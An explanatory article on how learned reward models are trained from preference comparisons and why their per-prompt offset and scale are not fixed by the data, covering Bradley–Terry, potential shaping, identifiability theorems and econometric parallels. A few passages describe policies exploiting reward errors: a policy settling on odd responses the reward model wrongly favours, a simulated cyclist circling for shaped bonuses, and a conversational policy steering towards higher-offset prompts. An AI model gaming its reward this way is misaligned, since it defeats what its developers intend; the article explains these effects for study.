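# Comparing and reporting learned reward models when scale and offset are arbitrary

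## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to estimate how good the response is. Language model developers use it in place of a human reader because people can read only a small part of what the models write. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a language model so that its responses get higher scores.

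Most reward models learn from comparisons in which annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Annotators do not record how good either response is, so a score of 7 from the resulting model has no fixed meaning. The comparisons determine only some features of the scores, and two reward models can agree on every comparison but give very different scores. This matters to anyone who averages scores, sets a threshold on them or compares them between models, because the features they rely on may come from accidents of training rather than from the data.

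### From preference pairs to scores

Each training example contains a prompt x, a response y1 that the annotator preferred, and a response y2 that they rejected. Developers collect comparisons rather than grades because people find comparisons easier. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that an annotator may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate or safer. The labels can also come from another AI system or from an automatic check of the answer.

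To get from comparisons to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It supposes that every item has a positive strength p, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability

p1 / (p1 + p2).

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score: p = exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r1) then gives

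1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))) = σ(r1 − r2),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points it wins 88% of the time.

This formula describes real annotators only if the assumptions listed by Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* hold. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. (Using a normal distribution instead gives an older model that L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927.)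 Real annotators also get tired, misread instructions and disagree about values, so Zhao treats the Bradley-Terry model as a convenient approximation, useful because it gives a simple loss.

That loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice. For a single pair it is

−log σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

and training adjusts the network to make the average over all pairs as small as possible. If the network scores the two responses equally, the pair contributes 0.69. A one-point lead for the preferred response brings this down to 0.31, while a one-point lead for the rejected response raises it to 1.31. The pressure on the network to widen a gap is 1 − σ(gap), so it is close to its maximum for pairs that the network has badly the wrong way round and fades towards zero for pairs that it already separates by a wide margin.

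The network is usually a language model in which developers have replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters. Developers use a network because the comparisons are so sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the public "arena" where visitors vote between chatbots. The arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, over 26,000 for each on average, which was enough to estimate each chatbot's strength directly. A typical response in a reward model's training set appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come from what the network has learned about similar text. The same is true of every new response the model scores after training.

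The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding one constant to every score changes no probability, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because both scores in a pair belong to the same prompt. Zhao proves this by showing that C(x) cancels in (r(x, y1) + C(x)) − (r(x, y2) + C(x)).

### Two models that agree on every ranking

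For example, suppose two reward models, A and B, score the same six responses, three to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 13 |
| 1 | b | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | c | −1 | 7 |
| 2 | d | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | e | 3 | −5 |
| 2 | f | 2 | −8 |

Both models rank a above b above c, and d above e above f. Their scores are related by B = 3A + C(x), where C(x) is 10 for prompt 1 and −14 for prompt 2. For response a, this gives 3 × 1 + 10 = 13, and for response d, 3 × 4 − 14 = −2. The factor 3 is a difference of scale, and C(x) is a prompt offset, a quantity added to the scores of all responses to one prompt.

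Annotators commonly rank several responses to a prompt. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, and the developers averaged the losses over these pairs so that prompts with many responses would not dominate. Suppose annotators rank the three responses to each prompt in the example in the same order as the two models, which gives three pairs per prompt. Under Model A, the gaps for prompt 1 are 1 (a over b), 1 (b over c) and 2 (a over c), with losses of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.13, or 0.25 on average. Prompt 2 has the same gaps and therefore the same average loss, even though Model A's scores for it are all three points higher.

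### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens developed a vocabulary for this kind of situation. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposes classifying scales by how their numbers can be transformed and still serve their purpose.

An ordinal scale records only order, such as a ranking of cities from coldest to hottest, so any transformation that keeps the order leaves it intact. An interval scale also gives meaning to the size of differences, but its zero and unit are conventions. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the standard examples, and multiplying a Celsius temperature by 9/5 and adding 32 converts it to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as kelvin, has a true zero, so only its unit is arbitrary.

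The last two are easy to confuse because their numbers look alike. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because zero on the Celsius scale does not mean an absence of temperature. In kelvins, the two objects are at about 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.1.

Stevens concluded from the classification that a statistic suits a scale if it remains valid under the transformations the scale permits. Medians and percentiles are suitable for an ordinal scale. Means and standard deviations require at least an interval scale, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) requires a ratio scale. Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data, often with useful results, and Stevens saw little point in forbidding it but advised caution about the conclusions.

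For prompt 1, Model A's scores convert to Model B's by multiplying by 3 and adding 10, the same kind of conversion as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Prompt 2 has the same multiplier but a different constant. The scores are like temperatures from towns whose thermometers have degrees of the same size but each have their own, unrecorded zero. Stevens's list of scale types does not include such a scale.

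A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can score a single image without a second one for comparison, but the loss does not make a given threshold mean the same thing for two different prompts. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses this loss, yet it describes the output of models that score generated images as an "absolute quality assessment" and recommends it for thresholding and filtering. Zhao instead advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and not reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

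### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the response with the highest score.

Developers also filter training data with reward models. They score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep the top fraction, or everything above a threshold. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies this practice and keeps the best-scoring 30% in its main experiments. It points out that best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, while this kind of filter also compares responses to different prompts.

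A third use is evaluation. Developers can have the old and new versions of a language model answer the same set of prompts, then compare their average reward scores to see whether the new version is better. Reward models are themselves ranked on leaderboards. RewardBench, the first benchmark built for them, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

Reinforcement learning makes the heaviest demands on the scores, and the theory of comparing rewards has adopted its vocabulary. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), illustrates the terms with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery level, which is either high or low. In each state it chooses an action, which can be to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, to go back and recharge.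 The battery then ends up high or low with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A transition is a step from a state, through an action, to the next state. Each transition carries a reward, which is 1 for every can collected and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. A reward function, in the general sense, assigns a number to each possible transition. The states, actions, probabilities and rewards together are called a finite Markov decision process.

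The robot's policy is its way of choosing, given by the probability of each action in each state. Searching brings in more cans now but may drain the battery, so one cannot judge a policy by its next reward alone. What counts is the return, the sum of the rewards over time. Usually the sum includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains as setting the present value of future rewards:

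return = R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + …

With γ = 0.9, a can the robot collects on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The aim of reinforcement learning is to find an optimal policy, which is one with the highest possible expected return.

In the usual form of RLHF, answering a prompt is a one-step problem, which makes it much simpler than collecting cans. Another chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the prompt x as the state, the entire response y as the action, and the reward model's score r(x, y) as the reward. The episode ends after the response, which doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so there are no later rewards to plan for or discount, and the return is just r(x, y). Researchers call a one-step problem like this a bandit, after the slot machine, and *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classes it as a special case of the Markov decision process.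 The policy is the language model itself, which writes response y to prompt x with probability π(y | x).

In practice developers do not train a policy to maximize the score and nothing else. A reward model is reliable only for text somewhat like its training data, and a policy under no restraint can settle on odd responses that happen to score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With π_ref for the reference policy, usually the language model as it stood before this stage of training, the quantity to maximize is the average over prompts and responses of

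r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The second term grows when the policy makes a response much more likely than the reference policy did, and the weight β sets how heavily that increase is penalized. A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started to increase the score. The score and the penalty are in the same units, so a developer who chooses β also decides how much departure from the reference policy one point of reward can offset.

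## The offset: what preference data leave free

Models A and B differ in both scale and offset. We can change the offset alone by adding 10 to Model A's scores for prompt 1 and subtracting 14 from its scores for prompt 2. The resulting model, A′, gives responses a, b and c scores of 11, 10 and 9, and responses d, e and f scores of −10, −11 and −12. No number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can distinguish A from A′.

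### Why the offset cancels

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, and adding C(x) to both scores leaves that difference unchanged. Model A′ therefore has the same loss as Model A on every pair.

Rankings of three or more responses don't determine the offset either. The usual model for them, Plackett–Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. A response's chance of being the next choice is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the responses still available. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) includes a short proof that the offset cancels, because it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(C(x)). Under both A and A′, the ranking a, b, c has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

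One can also run the argument backwards to check that nothing except the offset is free. If y1 beats y2 with probability p, the Bradley–Terry model implies a gap of log(p / (1 − p)). With unlimited data on prompt 1, a win rate of 73% for a over b puts a one point above b, and the same rate for b over c puts c one point below. Taking b as a reference, we then know every score relative to b, and the only unknown is the score of b itself. That unknown is the offset. (The assumed amount of noise in the labels sets the size of a point.)

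This requires a chain of comparisons linking each response to the reference. If nobody compares c with a or b, the data also leave c's position free, and its score depends entirely on how the network generalizes from other text.

### One constant or one for each prompt

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes Bradley–Terry reward models as invariant to additive shifts in the reward scale. This is true, but a reader could wrongly conclude that only one constant is free for the whole model. That would be a much smaller problem, because the scores would then form an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius. Model A scores f one point higher than a, and adding the same constant to both scores would preserve that difference.

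When each prompt has its own arbitrary constant, the difference between the scores of *f* and *a* is meaningless. Model A′ fits the data equally well and scores *f* 23 points below *a*. A dataset with 50,000 prompts leaves 50,000 of these constants undetermined.

The offset is harmless in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, at least as far as the best policy is concerned. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, calls two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. That policy has a known formula,

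π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x) / β), and this factor cancels. If the reference policy writes a, b and c equally often and β is 1, the optimal policy writes them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whether one uses Model A or A′.

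*Direct Preference Optimization* uses this freedom to select, from all the equivalent rewards, the one for which Z(x) = 1. This reward equals β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), so responses can be scored using the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to them. For prompt 1, the scores are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, with the same one-point gaps as in Model A.

An offset can still make the optimal policy harder to reach. Common training algorithms use sampled responses to estimate how to improve the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that these estimates can vary so much that learning becomes unstable unless the reward is normalized for each prompt.

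### Data sources and applications

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general method for determining whether this kind of ambiguity matters. It treats a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data the source would produce in unlimited quantity. Reward functions that produce the same data form a class, and no learning algorithm can use those data to tell them apart. An application, such as finding an optimal policy, is also a function of the reward, and it groups reward functions that give the same output into classes.

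A data source is sufficient for an application if each of the source's classes lies inside one of the application's classes. The application's output will then be right whichever reward the learner picks from those that fit the data.

Comparisons within prompts put Models A and A′ in the same class. Best-of-n sampling returns a for prompt 1 and d for prompt 2 under either model, and would do so under any other offsets, so these comparisons determine its output. They do not determine the average score of those two responses, which is 2.5 under Model A and 0.5 under A′. They also do not determine the output of a filter that keeps the best two of all six responses, which is d and e under Model A and a and b under A′.

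Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. No processing of within-prompt comparisons alone can therefore recover the offsets. Combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone if each settles something that the other leaves open.

These results describe the best case, in which data are unlimited and the learner's assumptions about how the data arise are exactly right.

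### Potential shaping

In tasks with several steps, the ambiguity takes a more general form. Researchers first studied this form because designers of reinforcement learning systems often add bonuses to the reward to make a task easier to learn, and need to know which bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that must move right through four positions to reach a goal. Each move between positions earns −1 and the final step into the goal earns 100, so the direct route returns 97. Suppose the designer adds 3 to every move to the right. Moving right and then back left now returns 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that repeats this forever can collect more reward than one that goes to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw something similar in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards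 a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

Taking the bonus back when the bicycle moves left solves the problem. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal has a potential of 9, and each move's reward changes by the potential of the new position minus that of the old one. A move right and back now returns −2, as in the original task. The direct route returns 106, which is 9 more than in the original task. Every other route from the first position to the goal also gains 9, because the bonuses on any detour sum to zero.

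With a discount factor γ, the bonus for a step from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential. This is potential shaping. Over an endless trajectory that starts in s0, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) + … = −Φ(s0).

Everything except −Φ(s0) cancels, so shaping changes the return of every trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, and that any other added bonus can change them unless one assumes more about the environment.

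### What different comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues analyse five kinds of comparison in these terms. In four of them, the judge compares either trajectories or fragments, with or without noise. A trajectory is a complete run from one of the environment's starting states, while a fragment is any finite stretch of steps, which can begin in any state and can be empty. A noisy judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, with returns in place of scores and a known amount of noise, while a noiseless judge always prefers the higher return. In the fifth kind, the judge compares lotteries, which are gambles over trajectories, and prefers the one with the higher average return.

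| What the judge compares | What the data leave free |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise (Theorem 3.8) | Nothing |
| Trajectories, with noise (Theorem 3.9) | Potential shaping, with the same potential at every starting state |
| Fragments, without noise (Theorem 3.10) | At least the scale and, in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Trajectories, without noise (Theorem 3.11) | At least the scale and the same kind of shaping as in Theorem 3.9 |
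| Lotteries over trajectories (Theorem 3.12) | Exactly the scale and that kind of shaping |

All five also leave free the reward for any transition that can't appear in the things the judge compares.

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward's zero point as well as differences in reward, because the judge can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the judge prefers the step 73% of the time and the noise is the standard amount, the step's reward must be 1.

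Comparisons between complete trajectories do not fix a zero for returns. They determine how far each trajectory's return lies above or below that of a reference trajectory, but not the reference's own return, so all returns are known only up to a single additive constant. Skalse and colleagues show that adding a constant to every return amounts to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. The constant must be the same for all starting states because the judge can compare trajectories that start in different states.

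Removing the noise makes the data less informative, because a judge who makes more mistakes on close pairs reveals how close they are as well as which is better. How much information is lost depends on the environment. Suppose one action always earns 1, another always earns 1.9, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second action once. This tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards, so only the scale is free. But if a trajectory can contain at most one nonzero reward, there are no such ties, and rewards of 1, 2 and 10 lead to the same noiseless comparisons as rewards of 1, 9 and 10.

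This matters when the outcome of an action is uncertain. An agent might have to choose between a certain reward of 2 and a coin toss between 1 and 10. The toss is better because it is worth 5.5 on average. If we change the 2 to 9, the certain reward is better, although no noiseless comparison of fragments has changed. This is why Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons are enough to compute an optimal policy but noiseless comparisons of fragments sometimes aren't.

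Lotteries recover the missing information without noise. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 10, a one-in-nine chance of getting 10 rather than 1 is as good as a certain 2, since 10 × 1/9 + 1 × 8/9 = 2. If the middle reward were 9, the chance would have to be eight in nine. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result for what economists call utility, a number for how much someone values an outcome. If a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, their preferences determine the utilities up to a positive affine transformation, which means that one may replace each utility u by au + b, with any positive a and any b, but may not change the utilities in any other way. With a = 2 and b = 5, for example, the values 1, 2 and 10 become 7, 9 and 25, and a one-in-nine chance of 25 rather than 7 is still worth the middle value.

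Theorem 3.12 applies this result to returns. The factor a multiplies every reward, and the constant b corresponds to potential shaping with a shared starting potential. Returns therefore lie on an interval scale in Stevens's sense, and the same zero and unit apply to every trajectory in the environment.

### From trajectories to prompts

For language models, the comparisons are more restricted than in any of these theorems. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a series of steps, in each of which the model adds one token (a word or part of a word). The prompt is the starting state, each later state is the text so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. A complete response is a trajectory, and both responses in a preference pair start from the same prompt.

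If annotators also compared responses to different prompts, Theorem 3.9 would apply and all prompts would have to share one constant. With comparisons only within prompts, there is nothing to link a response to prompt 1 with a response to prompt 2. One needs a separate reference response for each prompt, and each of these has its own unknown return. The starting potentials no longer have to be equal. Since shaping changes the return of every trajectory from x by −Φ(x), the prompt offset is

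C(x) = −Φ(x).

Without discounting, the potentials after intermediate tokens can also shift reward between tokens without changing the total, a freedom that doesn't appear when the whole response is treated as one step. Suppose response a has three tokens and Model A assigns its score of 1 to the last, so the token rewards are 0, 0 and 1. Let the potential be 0 for the prompt, 0.6 after the first token, 0.8 after the second and 0 for the finished response. The token rewards become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which still add up to 1. If the prompt's potential is −10 instead, the first token's reward rises to 10.6 and the total to 11, which is the score that Model A′ gives to a.

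Comparisons of finished responses therefore do not determine how much each token contributed. In one example, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary and the level of the position, and computed token rewards from a model trained by direct preference optimization. These rewards identified the incorrect words. The result is encouraging, but it concerns the reward that the training method selects. Other rewards in the same class could divide the total among the tokens quite differently.

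### When the environment changes

Potential shaping is safe to ignore when looking for an optimal policy, even if the environment changes. Another kind of ambiguity, which arises when the reward for an action depends on the next state, is safe to ignore only while the environment stays the same. Suppose that when the can-collecting robot searches with a high battery, the battery is equally likely to end up high or low, and the search earns 2 either way. A different reward function gives 6 if the battery ends up high and −2 if it ends up low. The average is still 2, so the robot's optimal policy is the same. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state.

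If the robot gets a better battery, which stays high 90% of the time, the original reward for searching is still 2, but the altered one averages 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 2 = 5.2. The error can be arbitrarily large. For example, rewards of 124.5 for ending high and −120.5 for ending low average 2 with the old battery and 100 with the new one. Theorem 4.2 generalizes this. For any choice of target values, some S′-redistribution leaves the average rewards unchanged in the training environment but produces exactly those targets in the new environment, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. A reward learned perfectly in the training environment could therefore be arbitrarily wrong in the new one.

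The theorem applies to anyone who infers a reward from a policy, for example from an expert's demonstrations, because the policies in question depend only on the average reward of each action. It does not apply to comparisons between individual trajectories with the noise of Theorem 3.9. A judge who sees how each search ended would reveal the difference between 124.5 and −120.5.

The theorem also requires a reward that can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier analyses missed part of the ambiguity because they restricted the reward in this way. In text generation, the restriction loses no generality because the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state.

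The prompt offset is harmless in the one-step problem, where a response has no influence on the next prompt, but it can cause trouble in a conversation, where a response does. Suppose a developer adds up a reward model's scores over two turns, starting from prompt 1. Response a leads the user to send prompt 2, where the best reply is d. Response b leads the user to send prompt 1 again, where the best reply is a. Under Model A, the first path scores 1 + 4 = 5 and the second scores 0 + 1 = 1. Under Model A′, the first path scores 11 − 10 = 1 and the second scores 10 + 11 = 21. The two models fit the preference data equally well, but a policy trained on A′ would learn to give the worse answer first because it leads back to the prompt with the larger offset.

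## The scale: what sets it and what it changes

Under the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying a reward model's scores changes what it predicts about annotators, but adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not. The scale is therefore not arbitrary in the way the offset is, though people often describe it that way. For example, suppose model A scores response a one point above response b, and model B scores it three points above. Model A then predicts that annotators will choose a 73% of the time, and model B predicts 95%. If a hundred annotators compare the two responses, their choices will show which prediction is closer.

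If annotators choose a 73% of the time, Model A's average loss on the pair is 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31 = 0.58, while Model B's is 0.73 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 3.05 = 0.86. Model B's loss is higher because it assigns a very low probability to the labels against a. If the true rate is 95%, Model B does better, with a loss of 0.19 against 0.36. With enough labels on each pair, only one size of gap minimizes the loss, and this fixes the scale.

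### A gap measured in noise

The unit that the labels fix is a unit of disagreement between annotators. The Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between an annotator's errors on two responses to be standard logistic, and the word "standard" settles how large the errors are. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write out a more general version in which each prompt has its own noise level q(x). An annotator then prefers y1 to y2 with probability

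σ((r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)) / q(x)).

Only the ratio of the gap to the noise affects the labels. A true gap of 1 with a noise level of 1 gives 73% agreement, and so does a true gap of 3 with a noise level of 3. Training with the ordinary loss amounts to assuming that q is 1 for every prompt, so the network learns the true reward divided by the noise. The scale is arbitrary only in the sense that nobody knows the size of the noise in any other unit. Skalse and colleagues' theorems that noisy comparisons determine the scale also assume that the noise level is known.

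A gap in these units measures how reliably people agree, which can be very different from how much is at stake. Nearly everyone prefers a letter without a typo to the same letter with one, so the gap is large even though the typo hardly matters. Annotators might split 60 to 40 over two pieces of medical advice because the mistake in one is hard to spot. The gap is then only 0.4, even though following the wrong advice could be dangerous.

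The unit can also change from prompt to prompt. Suppose the better response leads by a true gap of 1 on two prompts. The first asks for a sum that annotators can check, with a noise level of 0.5, and the second asks for a poem, with a noise level of 2. The learned gaps are then 2 and 0.5, and the agreement rates are 88% and 62%. So each prompt can have its own unknown scale factor as well as its own unknown offset.

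*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from the same observation. It treats the quality of a response as a random quantity and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response's quality distribution has the same fixed shape. It instead proposes a reward model that learns a separate probability distribution over a finite set of ratings for each response, so a wide distribution can represent an uncertain judgment.

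### The same problem in econometrics

Market researchers and economists met this problem long before reward models existed. They estimate how much people value a product's features from people's choices, usually with a multinomial logit model, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, pointed out that few marketing researchers recognized that the scale of the estimated utilities in this model shrinks as the variance of the errors grows.

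Suppose a survey gives a coefficient of −1 for price and 2 for quality. A second survey, of people with the same tastes but twice as much noise in their answers, would give −0.5 and 1. A researcher who compared only the price coefficients would wrongly conclude that the second group cared less about price. Swait and Louviere proposed a test that treats equality of tastes and equality of scale as separate hypotheses. Here the tastes are equal, because a common factor of 2 accounts for both differences.

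Modelers usually fix the unit by convention. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, sets the scale parameter to 1 because choices cannot identify it, but notes that the parameter still exists. At the extremes, people choose every option equally often when the noise is infinite and always choose the best one when there is no noise.

Different models set the scale by different conventions. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, part of a statistics program's manual, explains that the logit convention gives each option's error a variance of π²/6, or about 1.6. Coefficients are therefore about 1.3 times as large as they would be with an error variance of 1. Similarly, a reward model that used Thurstone's normal distribution instead of the logistic could produce scores of a different size for the same annotators.

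Noise can also vary between people in the same survey. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* allows some consumers to choose more randomly than others, which shrinks all of the noisier consumers' coefficients together. Davis, Burton and Kragt review several models of this type and repeat a warning from Hess and Rose (2012) that even a model that lets both taste and noise vary may be unable to separate the two. A developer who pools labels from experts and crowd workers faces the same difficulty.

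### When the labels do not set the scale

Even with q set to 1 by convention, the labels determine the scale only if some of them disagree. If 99 out of 100 annotators choose a over b, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is log 99, or about 4.6. If all 100 choose a, no gap minimizes the loss, because a larger one always gives a lower loss.

Most training sets are closer to the second case, because most pairs have only one label. Khorasani and colleagues examined the training data of two public preference datasets after removing ties: HelpSteer2, which had 6,766 comparisons over 6,765 prompts, and HelpSteer3, which had 36,299 comparisons over 22,756 prompts. For 22,112 of the HelpSteer3 prompts, annotators had compared only one pair of responses. Such data does not limit the scale of a network large enough to rank every training pair correctly.

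The earlier example, where annotators all rank a above b above c, has this property, which statisticians call separability. Model B's average loss on the three pairs is 0.03, compared with 0.25 for Model A, and multiplying Model A's scores by 10 brings its loss below 0.0001. Noiseless comparisons are compatible with any positive scale, but the Bradley–Terry loss is always lower at a larger scale.

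In practice, then, the scale depends partly on how long training lasts. The pressure to widen a gap is 1 − σ(gap), which shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. If gradient descent acted directly on the gap for a single pair, in very small steps from zero, reaching a given gap would take gap + exp(gap) − 1 units of time. Model A's gap of 1 would take 2.7 units, Model B's gap of 3 would take 22, and a gap of 6 would take 408. In a real network, all pairs share the same parameters, so the growth follows a different curve, but on separable data it still continues for as long as training does.

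Regularization, a penalty on large values, gives the scale a finite optimum, but the developer chooses the weight of the penalty. If we add (λ/2) × gap² to the loss for a pair with one label, the best gap satisfies 1 − σ(gap) = λ × gap. A weight of 0.27 gives a gap of 1 and a weight of 0.016 gives a gap of 3, but the label is the same in both cases, so we can't learn anything about the annotators from this difference.

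Held-out pairs can show how far the scale has drifted. If a reward model predicts 95% agreement on a set of new pairs but ranks only 73% of them correctly, its reward gaps are about three times too large for those pairs. This check averages over the held-out data, so it can miss errors that differ between prompts.

### When the model of the annotators is wrong

More labels do not determine the scale if the annotators' preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proved that if no set of scores reproduces the true preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developers sampled for comparison, even with unlimited data.

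Suppose annotators prefer a to b 73% of the time, b to c 73% of the time, and a to c also 73% of the time. No scores can fit all three rates, since two gaps of 1 would add up to a gap of 2 and imply 88% for the last pair. The fitted scores have to compromise, and the compromise depends on how often each pair occurs:

| How often developers sample a, b and c | Fitted gap, a over b | Fitted gap, b over c | Fitted gap, a over c |
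|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.11 |

The annotators and their preferences are the same in both rows, but the scale in the first is 1.65 times the scale in the second. When b is common, the fit depends mostly on comparisons with b, so the adjacent gaps stay near 1. When b is rare, the fit pulls the gap between a and c down towards 1, which shrinks the adjacent gaps.

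Munos and colleagues also show that, for each response, the fitted model correctly predicts the win rate against a randomly sampled opponent. In the first row, the model predicts that a beats b 71% of the time and c 86% of the time. Both rates are wrong, but the errors cancel when we weight the opponents by how often they occur.

In this symmetric example, sampling changes only the scale. In general, it can change the gaps by different factors, and then no single correction would make the two fits agree. Munos and colleagues instead train a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly. This model doesn't have to summarize each response in one number, so it depends much less on the sampling.

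### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators can also record how strongly they prefer a response, and Khorasani and colleagues ask when this would separate the reward from the noise. They suppose that each strength label corresponds to a known lead m, measured in units of reward, and consider the quantity

t = (gap − m) / q.

They call m a margin. Without it, doubling both the gap and the noise would leave t unchanged. A known lead can prevent this because it doesn't double with them.

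According to their Theorem 4.1, even when the leads are known, the values of t for one prompt determine q and all the compared gaps if and only if the leads cannot be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each response.

For example, suppose the leads are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c, and 2 for a over c. Assigning 2, 1 and 0 to a, b and c reproduces these leads, so the condition fails. Gaps of 2, 2 and 4 with a noise level of 1 give t values of 1, 1 and 2, and so do gaps of 3, 3 and 6 with a noise level of 2.

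Now let all three leads be 1. No three numbers reproduce them, since two steps of 1 from a to c add up to 2. The gap for a over b plus the gap for b over c must equal the gap for a over c, so the gaps cancel if we add the first two values of t and subtract the third. This leaves −(1 + 1 − 1)/q = −1/q. If the result is −0.5, the noise level is 2. Two comparisons of the same pair with different leads would also determine the noise level, because subtracting one value of t from the other removes the gap.

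Existing data rarely meet these conditions. Among comparisons between distinct responses, Khorasani and colleagues found that the leads met the condition at none of the prompts in HelpSteer2 and at 12 in HelpSteer3. The theorem also assumes that the values of t are known, but a dataset contains only labels. It requires the leads to be in units of reward as well. If annotators say "much better" when they feel sure, the label measures the gap relative to the noise, and we cannot use it to separate the gap from the noise.

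Khorasani and colleagues could not settle which of these readings is right. For pairs in HelpSteer3 where all the other annotators preferred the same response, they checked whether one held-out annotator preferred it too. The held-out annotator did so 96.35% of the time when the others expressed weak preferences and 100% when they expressed strong ones. Strength labels therefore carry information, but either a larger reward gap or a lower noise level would produce this pattern.

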